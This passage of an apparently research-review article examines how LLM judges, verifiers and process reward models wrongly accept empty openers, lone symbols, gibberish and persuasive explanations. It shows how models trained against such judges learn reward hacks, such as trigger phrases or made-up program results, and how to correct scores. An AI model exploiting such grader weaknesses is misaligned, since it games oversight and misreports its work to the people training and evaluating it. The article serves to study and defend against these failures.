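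Other results fit the hypothesis less well. With the original prompt, which allowed no written reasoning, both Claude and Llama 3 70B accepted more empty answers on AIME than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-72B accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it could not see the question, which solving the question can't explain. The hypothesis may hold for only some judges and datasets.

To test whether a judge is comparing its own solution with the reference, an experimenter could replace the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that does this would reject an answer consisting only of a colon, because its solution would no longer match the reference. If the judge accepts the colon as often as before, it must be doing something else.

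One alternative explanation is that the judge mistakes the reference for the submitted answer. Thakur and colleagues suggested this to explain why judges accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. The layout of Zhao and colleagues' prompt could encourage the mistake, because the reference comes directly after the answer and looks like a continuation of it if the answer is "Thought process:". But when the researchers removed the question and kept the layout the same, acceptance on GSM8K fell to zero, so the layout alone isn't enough to make a judge accept these answers. In the prompt that Lyu and colleagues used, the reference comes before the answer, and Qwen2.5-7B still accepted the opening phrase.

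### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train the judge on many empty answers. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, an answer from a small Qwen model, and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it wrong. For a question about students' donations, for example, the first sentence only restated the task of finding the mode, median and average.

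They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples to produce judges named Master-RM. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added sentences. The 7B version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and at most 2.9%. The 32B version accepted 0.8% on average and at most 5.4%. The added examples were full sentences, but both versions also rejected nearly all the punctuation marks, so the training generalized beyond the phrases it included.

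However, most of the improvement did not come from the new examples. An earlier verifier, Multi-sub RM, started from the same 7B model and used only the original 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Average acceptance of empty answers | Highest acceptance | κ with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
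| Master-RM-7B, 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training in grading removed more than nine-tenths of the false acceptances, though part of that drop may be due to the untrained model's different prompt. The extra examples removed most of the rest. This matters when a judge is used to train another model, because that model can exploit even one phrase the judge wrongly accepts. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B.

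There is little sign that adding 20,000 examples, all labelled wrong, made the judge, Master-RM-7B, reject too much. On VerifyBench, a separate set of answers with human labels, it was right 94.45% of the time, compared with 95.00% for Multi-sub RM. On the harder version, it was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Multi-sub RM.

Qwen2.5-72B supplied the verdicts for the 160,000 examples, although it accepts two-thirds of empty answers itself. The judges trained on those verdicts evidently do not share this fault, probably because Qwen2.5-72B was grading genuine attempts, on which it is reliable.

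These results cover ten fixed answers, but a model in training can keep trying new ones. Zhao and colleagues do not report a training run with Master-RM as the judge, so its resistance to a model rewarded for fooling it remains untested. They also note that empty phrases can occur later in an answer, such as when a model claims to be checking its work, but the examples they added contain only opening sentences.

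### Verifiers that explain and verifiers that only decide

Huang and colleagues compared generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with discriminative ones, which give only a verdict. They had trained their own generative verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. On the difficult answers that a matching rule had rejected, the training raised the share of correct answers the verifier accepted from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

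They then used the verifier, which was more accurate on ordinary answers, to reward a model during training. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose suddenly, but GPT-4o's grades for the same model's answers did not. The model had begun to submit a single "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

To compare verifiers, the researchers built 13 kinds of trick answer and tried them on 471 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage accepted for three of these kinds. The last column covers answers that claim to be correct and mention a proof but do not give one.

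| Verifier | Symbols only | Gibberish | Unsupported claim of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B (discriminative) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
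| xVerify-3B (discriminative) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The two xVerify models rejected almost all of these answers, although one of them is very small. Huang and colleagues also used xVerify-3B as the reward in a full training run. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's grades, and the model being trained never learned to exploit it.

They offer two reasons for the difference. First, a trick answer can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, and so its verdict, while a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning. Second, a discriminative verifier's training focuses entirely on separating right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

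The first reason can't be the full explanation. Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also output one word with no reasoning, and Llama 3 70B still accepted 80.6% of the empty answers. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM output one word too, but their developers trained them on graded answers, and they are robust. Training on verdicts may therefore matter more than the form of the output. A fairer comparison would train the same base model twice on the same graded answers, once to give only the verdict and once to reason first.

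Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of symbol-only answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, but between 18% and 91% of blanks and punctuation marks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, depending on the dataset. The prompts probably explain most of this difference. Huang and colleagues left out the question for judges without special training. When Zhao and colleagues did the same, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.0% to 6.8% of blanks and punctuation marks on the three mathematics datasets.

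An average over a whole category can also hide a judge's serious weakness to one particular answer. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the symbol-only answers in Huang and colleagues' test. Lyu and colleagues later submitted only "{" as the answer to the same 471 problems, and the same model accepted it 69% of the time.

### Judges released in 2026

Two open models from 2026 gave very different results in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it rejected the other 12 trick answers every time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems and "{" on 84.7%, but it rejected almost everything else.

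Both models were given the same prompt, which did not include the question, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3.6's extended reasoning. Either setting could have affected the results. Even so, a recent model can reject the best-known opening phrases and accept a single bracket, so a new judge needs to be tested with more than the phrases that fooled older ones.

A limited search found no test of the original ten answers on closed models released in 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are not reliable estimates for their successors, which may have seen the published examples in training. If so, they could reject those examples and still accept others.

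## Plausible explanations attached to wrong answers

The blanks, symbols and opening phrases in Zhao and colleagues' tests contained no answer. Ordinary wrong answers usually come with an explanation, which may hide the mistake or expose it. Comparing explained and unexplained answers from different models can't show which effect the explanation has, because a model that explains well may also be right more often, so researchers need to show judges the same answer with different explanations.

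### One answer with several explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* introduced a benchmark called JUPE in October 2026. Its questions are about medical images, charts, and scenes that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Either of the two "correct" verdicts counted as acceptance.

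For each question, the image and the answer stayed fixed while the accompanying text changed. A plain justification was 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote to support its answer. A chain of thought was the reasoning the model produced with the answer. Each persuasive argument used one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, expert endorsement or threats. One control was generic text that mentioned no detail of the image, and the other was reasoning from a different question in the same field.

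Only the text accompanying each answer changes between conditions, so errors in the answer key can't easily produce a difference between them. Human annotators confirmed the key's answer for 93% of a sample, so a few "wrong" answers may be right, but the same answers are used in every row of the table. The table shows averages over the 14 judges, and changes in the decision criterion (c) and discriminability (d′) are relative to the answer alone.

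| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 54.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 25.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

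Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain justification, and 13.8 points less often when they came with a chain of thought. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because judges also accepted more correct answers. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 correct ones.

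The explanations therefore made judges more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 95% intervals for the change in d′ extend about 0.2 either side of the averages, so a modest gain or loss remains possible. The judges were lenient even without explanations, when their average rates correspond to a criterion c of about −0.5. Because slightly more than half of the answers were wrong, the best criterion would have been a little above zero.

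Explanations also reversed firm verdicts. With a plausible explanation attached, judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they called "definitely incorrect" when they saw the answer alone. With generic text attached instead, they accepted 10%, which roughly indicates how many verdicts change just because the prompt is longer.

On average, these judges answered only 52.1% of the questions correctly, so many of them could not have checked the answers well. The researchers therefore added 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy, and had GPT-5.4 mini invent a wrong answer to each. Persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate, from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points. Knowing the answer seems to reduce the effect, though invented answers may also be easier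 to reject than natural mistakes.

### What the text has to contain

Persuasive language had no effect beyond that of a plain justification. Three LLMs rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the techniques' effects on judges. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while dense factual argument, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

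Specific support for the answer mattered far more. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, so the presence of a paragraph alone does not explain the leniency. Reasoning from another question made all 14 judges stricter, and on average they then rejected more than half of the correct answers. The prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct, which irrelevant reasoning does not affect, so the judges evidently graded the answer and its explanation together.

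Two differences between the studies may explain why the result for generic text seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose judges accepted some reasoning openers more than 80% of the time. Both kinds of text introduce reasoning but contain none. However, the generic text accompanied an actual answer, which the judge could still compare with the image, while an opener was the entire submission. Zhao and colleagues' judges also had the reference answer, which JUPE's judges did not, and some may have compared it with their own solution instead of the submission.

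The prompts also differed. JUPE offered four verdicts in random order, which may weaken judges' tendency to reply "yes". Its generic text ended with a claim of only "moderate confidence", which could have caused some of the extra rejections. Most of its judges are also newer. An experiment could separate these explanations by submitting "Thought process:" both alone and attached to a wrong answer, with and without the reference. If judges accepted it mainly when it was submitted alone with the reference, the comparison with their own solution would be the most likely cause.

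### Judges that resisted and instructions that helped

The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. When the eight open-weight models saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points. The share fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six closed models and rose for the other two.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | With plain justification | Correct answers accepted, answer alone | With plain justification |
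|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3% | 86.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.3% | 89.6% | 81.0% | 95.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by the same amount with plausible text as with generic text, so the explanation's content made no difference. It was also the only closed model that ran with more than minimal reasoning, which may have helped. A plain justification made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising its d′ by 0.50. But generic text also raised its d′ by 0.29, so part of the gain probably had little to do with the explanation's content. The samples are small, and Luna's improvement on wrong answers amounts to ten verdicts. On a second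 set of 120 questions about objects in photographs, plain justifications raised Luna's false-acceptance rate from 25.0% to 29.2%.

GPT-5.4 mini accepted more wrong answers than any other judge, even when the answers had no explanation attached. It had written those answers, so it plausibly made the same mistakes when judging them.

Asking judges to reason before the verdict did not stop explanations from raising the ratings of wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, six open-weight judges gave wrong answers an average of 55.5 without an explanation and 69.6 with a plain one. When they reasoned first, the averages were 61.9 and 73.4, so the explanation had a smaller effect but both ratings were higher. The effect was larger when the explanation and the answer were merged into one response, as models normally write them. The plain explanation then raised the average from 55.0 to 77.7.

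The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the prompt of ten judges that saw persuasive arguments. With those arguments, the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers had fallen from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judge to be conservative raised the rate to 30.4%, and telling it to work out its own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it or be persuasive raised the rate by about one percentage point.

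Almost three-quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two judges, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The 12B model's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct ones. Its d′ stayed at 0.64, so the instruction reversed the leniency without making the judge better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Leaving out the explanation would have had much the same effect.

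### Records of checking that make overseers stricter

An explanation can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* gave five LLM overseers an assistant's restaurant recommendation, a set of customer reviews, and sometimes a record of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommended restaurant met them all or failed exactly one, and when it failed one, the prompt always included a review that revealed the fault.

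The record had four levels: none, a four-step summary, a check of each requirement in turn, and the same checks plus a claim to have verified one requirement again. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false and concerned the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. They ran every combination three times and analysed 4,551 verdicts.

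The false claims of checking did not make overseers accept wrong recommendations. The five overseers together rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without a record and 100% with the most elaborate one, and 98% of these rejections named the requirement that the restaurant broke. They instead rejected more correct recommendations. The most susceptible overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Each additional level multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about 1.44 on average. At that rate, an overseer that rejected 20% of correct recommendations without a record would reject about 43% with the longest one.

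Missing information caused some of the false rejections. When the reviews had no restaurant names, overseers cited difficulty linking the evidence to the recommended restaurant in about 60% of false rejections. Adding the names removed this complaint and greatly reduced false rejections. Longer records still increased false rejections by the three open-weight overseers, but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

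The task may explain why the shift went in the opposite direction from JUPE's. The prompt told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and it included the evidence that disproved the wrong ones. A step in the record might assert that a restaurant met the budget without quoting any evidence, which gives the overseer one more claim to check, whereas JUPE's explanations described particular details of the image. The experiment covers only errors that a careful reader could find in the prompt, so it does not show that a record would be harmless when the evidence is hidden or hard to interpret.

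### Justifications that help raters

In mathematics, an explanation can contain evidence that the answer alone does not, such as a mistake in the working. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 19 undergraduates and three LLMs (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) 40 answers to competition-style problems from MATH500, with and without the explanations.

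| Raters | Accuracy with answer alone | Accuracy with justification |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| LLMs, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |

The gain of almost 30 points in the first row exaggerates how much justifications help. The researchers chose equal numbers of answers that the LLMs had judged rightly and wrongly without reasoning, which kept the starting accuracy close to 50%. The second row is a fairer test and shows a gain of about six points. The justification seems to have helped about as much as the LLMs' own reasoning, since either one brought accuracy to about 85%. The students' small decline amounts to roughly four verdicts out of 152 and could easily be chance.

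For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues devised a measure that a rater can't raise just by accepting more answers. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the justification. They then average the raters' accuracy with the justification across the four groups. A rater that accepts everything scores 0.5, however many of the answers are correct.

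By this measure, training that made models more accurate did not make their justifications more useful. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, from the base model through training on example answers and then on preferences. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K word problems rose by up to 56 points, but the usefulness of its justifications peaked after training on example answers and then declined. Among wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they still accepted when shown one rose from 28.3% to 39.8% after preference training.

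The researchers suggest that preference training made wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the mistakes, which would agree with Wen and colleagues' results for human raters. But a more accurate model also gets a different, probably harder, set of questions wrong, and sorting answers by the raters' first verdict only partly controls for this. The same caution applies to the researchers' comparison of seven models, in which more accurate models tended to write less useful justifications, again mainly for wrong answers.

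Adding information to a justification reliably helped raters, but changing its style or making its stated confidence more accurate did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications after comparing several solutions to the same problem, which made contradictions between the solutions visible. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

### Reward models that score each step

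Process reward models score each step of an explanation, and developers can use the scores to choose between solutions or as the reward in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined whether these scores reflect sound reasoning or just text that resembles it. They mainly tested two open mathematics models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Skywork estimates the chance of success after each step, so the researchers used its last score as the reward for the whole solution. Qwen looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

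The researchers first had GPT-4o alter existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved most rewards by less than 0.1, as it should. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's reward by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions lowered Qwen's reward by 1 for some solutions but barely changed it for many others, while Skywork's penalties were weaker overall. A solution to the wrong question may contain no false step, which could explain why a model that checks for errors misses the mismatch.

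Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, but these first results support a narrower claim, since each model caught one kind of damage. In a harsher test, they used the reward model's internal gradients to search for a string of tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the average reward from the smallest Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same string raised it from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems from another year. The larger Skywork model reached only 0.35, and Qwen's reward fell. The strings typically contained formatting marks and words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

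Qwen resisted this search, but it could still be exploited in training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores. The rewards exceeded 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With Skywork as the grader, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen, it learned to write very little. This makes sense if the lowest-scoring step determines the reward, because a solution that makes few claims has few chances to be wrong.

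Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. Gupta and Joshi describe this as the share of the gain that vanished after rephrasing. If the reward had risen from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, rephrasing would have brought it back to about 0.64. Rephrasing hardly mattered in the first test, but those solutions came from models that had not been trained against the reward model, while this model had been rewarded for whatever wording scored well. A reward model can therefore appear insensitive to style on ordinary solutions and still have stylistic weaknesses that a model trained against it learns to exploit.

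The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but given the trained model's low accuracy, it was not a reward for correct mathematics either. The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could probably solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the reward model does not fully explain the low accuracy. It did, however, give the wrong solutions high scores.

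## What false acceptance does to reported scores and to training

Anyone who knows a judge's two error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the reported one. The effect on training is harder to correct, because the model being trained changes its answers in response to the judge's mistakes.

### Correcting a reported score

The answers a judge accepts are the correct ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it lets through, so

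reported accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false-acceptance rate

Solving the equation for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false-acceptance rate) / (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

The judge in the opening example accepted 25% of wrong answers, rejected 4% of correct ones and put the model's accuracy at 67.6%, so the model's true accuracy is (0.676 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.04), or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

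The denominator is Youden's index, J, which is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts both equally often. (P_c in Thakur and colleagues' guessing model is the same quantity.) The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. The judge above would give a model with a true accuracy of 70% a score of 74.7%, so a true lead of 10 points over the first model would appear as 7.1 points.

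The judge's two kinds of error cancel out only when a model's true accuracy equals the false-acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates, which is 86% here. The judge overstates the accuracy of models below 86% and understates it for models above it.

### How certain the corrected score is

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correctness they know. Lee and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, build an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

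[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

where r is the reported accuracy over n answers, t is the corrected accuracy, a and b are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance either side of t. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples, such as adding one acceptance and one rejection to each calibration group.)

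If the judge graded 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the corrected score is 60%, give or take about 7 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 67.6% ± 2.9 points, which is much narrower but excludes the true value. Having the judge grade a million answers would only reduce the margin from about 7 points to about 6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

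If people instead graded 200 of the model's answers without a judge, the margin would be 6.8 points, so in this example the judge adds almost nothing. When the two error rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that a corrected judge can beat human grading alone only if J exceeds about 0.71, meaning each error rate is below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

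Choosing the labelled answers well also narrows the interval. When both error rates are small, the best ratio of wrong to correct answers in the calibration set is roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/r − 1) × √(a / b)

For the judge above, the ratio is about 1.2. If the reported accuracy were 30%, the ratio would be almost 6, because most of the answers would be wrong and the false-acceptance rate would matter much more.

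### When the judge treats two models differently

The correction still works for a new model whose accuracy differs from that of the models in the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Earlier sections showed that they often don't. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 55%, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 25%. Its raw score is 73.1%. Correcting with the first model's error rates gives 67.7%, so the second model appears to lead by almost 8 points when it is really 5 points behind. Its lead in the raw scores was smaller, at 5.5 points. The correction divides by J, which enlarges any difference caused by the judge's errors, and the effect is greater when J is lower.

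Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such reversals in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
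|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With shared error rates, all four 95% intervals were wrong and lay entirely below zero. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed these misleadingly precise results, but in biology the intervals became too wide to use (−63.5 to +52.8 points with Mistral Large). On Gemma 3's biology answers, J was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other. The judges could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so their verdicts lacked information that no formula could recover.

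PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, did best overall. It takes a model's accuracy on its hand-labelled answers and adjusts that figure by the difference between the judge's scores on all the answers and on the labelled ones. It gives this adjustment little weight if the judge is uninformative, so errors don't grow as J falls. PPI++ still overestimated Gemma 3's lead in biology, and it needs labels for every model.

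Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning against sharing error rates between models. In mathematics, the intervals included zero, but sharing the error rates still produced a false lead, so passing the check doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for short and long answers separately and then averaging them. This helps only with differences that the chosen feature explains.

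Grading more answers doesn't solve the problem either. In the invented example, the second model's false lead of 5.5 points is statistically significant with 1,000 answers per model, and adding more answers only makes it more significant. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings were most likely when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. One likely reason is that even a small consistent bias stands out when a judge has little random error.

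### How errors weaken the training signal

In many forms of RLVR, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose a share s of the answers is correct, a and b are again the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, and the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. On average, wrong answers earn a and correct ones earn 1 − b, which equals a + J. The group average is a + J × s. After subtraction,

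signal for a correct answer = J × (1 − s)

signal for a wrong answer = −J × s

A perfect judge would give 1 − s and −s, so the errors multiply the whole signal by J. The false-acceptance rate has no separate effect, because it raises the average reward of every answer in the group equally. With a J of 0.71, training gets 71% of the signal that it would get from a perfect judge. (Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds a further factor.)

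*Rate or Fate?* (2026) follows this through a whole training run. If w is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then w changes over time at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

When J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and a smaller J only makes this take longer. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

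Some experiments come close to this prediction. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning. In a code-generation experiment, false acceptances also did slightly more harm than false rejections, even with J held at 0.3. The final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

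### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation fails when a judge's errors depend on what an answer contains. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question: two correct ones, five ordinary wrong ones, and a wrong one with a phrase that the judge always accepts. The judge makes no other mistakes, so its J is 0.83. Three of the eight answers earn a reward of 1, so the average is 0.375. After subtracting the average, the answer with the phrase gets the same signal as a correct one, +0.625. The phrase also works on every other question, whereas the model has to work out each correct answer separately. Once every answer contains the phrase, all the rewards are 1, subtracting the average leaves zero, and the model stops learning.

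In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker and adding one kind of error to it at a time. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
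| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo 16.2%. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The "Certainly" error led to a plateau, and the "python" error led to collapse.

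When the model used "Certainly", it put the word before its usual working, which was mostly correct. When it used "python", it wrote a program it could not run and made up the result. Because the checker rewarded these made-up results, the model stopped doing the calculations.

To predict which phrases do damage, Egashira and colleagues measured each phrase's conditional advantage. They scored the untrained model's answers with the exact checker, subtracted the group average, divided by the standard deviation, and averaged the results over the answers that contained the phrase. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are correct more often than the others. They then trained OLMo once for each of about 60 three-word phrases, including these four.

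| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases are about equally bad signs, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The model stopped producing the rarer one before it learned to rely on it. A model can't learn to use a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", and the "python" error did it no harm.

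A judge's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how the run will end. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer false acceptances at first than one that accepted them on both sides, yet both models ended up less accurate when trained with the one-sided checker. This is probably because a one-sided error rewards the model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

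False rejections that follow a learnable pattern are less harmful, because a model can usually learn to avoid them and must still answer correctly to earn a reward. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps turned the plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step, and even then, in most cases the models still produced the trigger, now together with correct working. These results come from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed, although a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model behaved the same way. In the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, a model learned to answer with openers, which shows that real judges can have such triggers too.

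### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some false acceptances give a model nothing to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. One set of runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, which average about three per task and let many broken programs through. The other rewarded it for passing a larger set, which averages 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

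The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both versions improved on the untrained model.

This is partly because many of the apparent false acceptances were not real. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test set would have failed and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. The rest were not proven wrong, and some would have failed only because of faults in the larger test set. Even so, the leaky tests rewarded more than 1,300 broken programs.

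The model did not learn to produce more wrong programs that pass the tests. Their share was at its long-run level from the first training steps and stayed there when training ran for twice as long. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task will rarely pass those for another, so the model had no answer like "Certainly" that it could learn to reuse across tasks.

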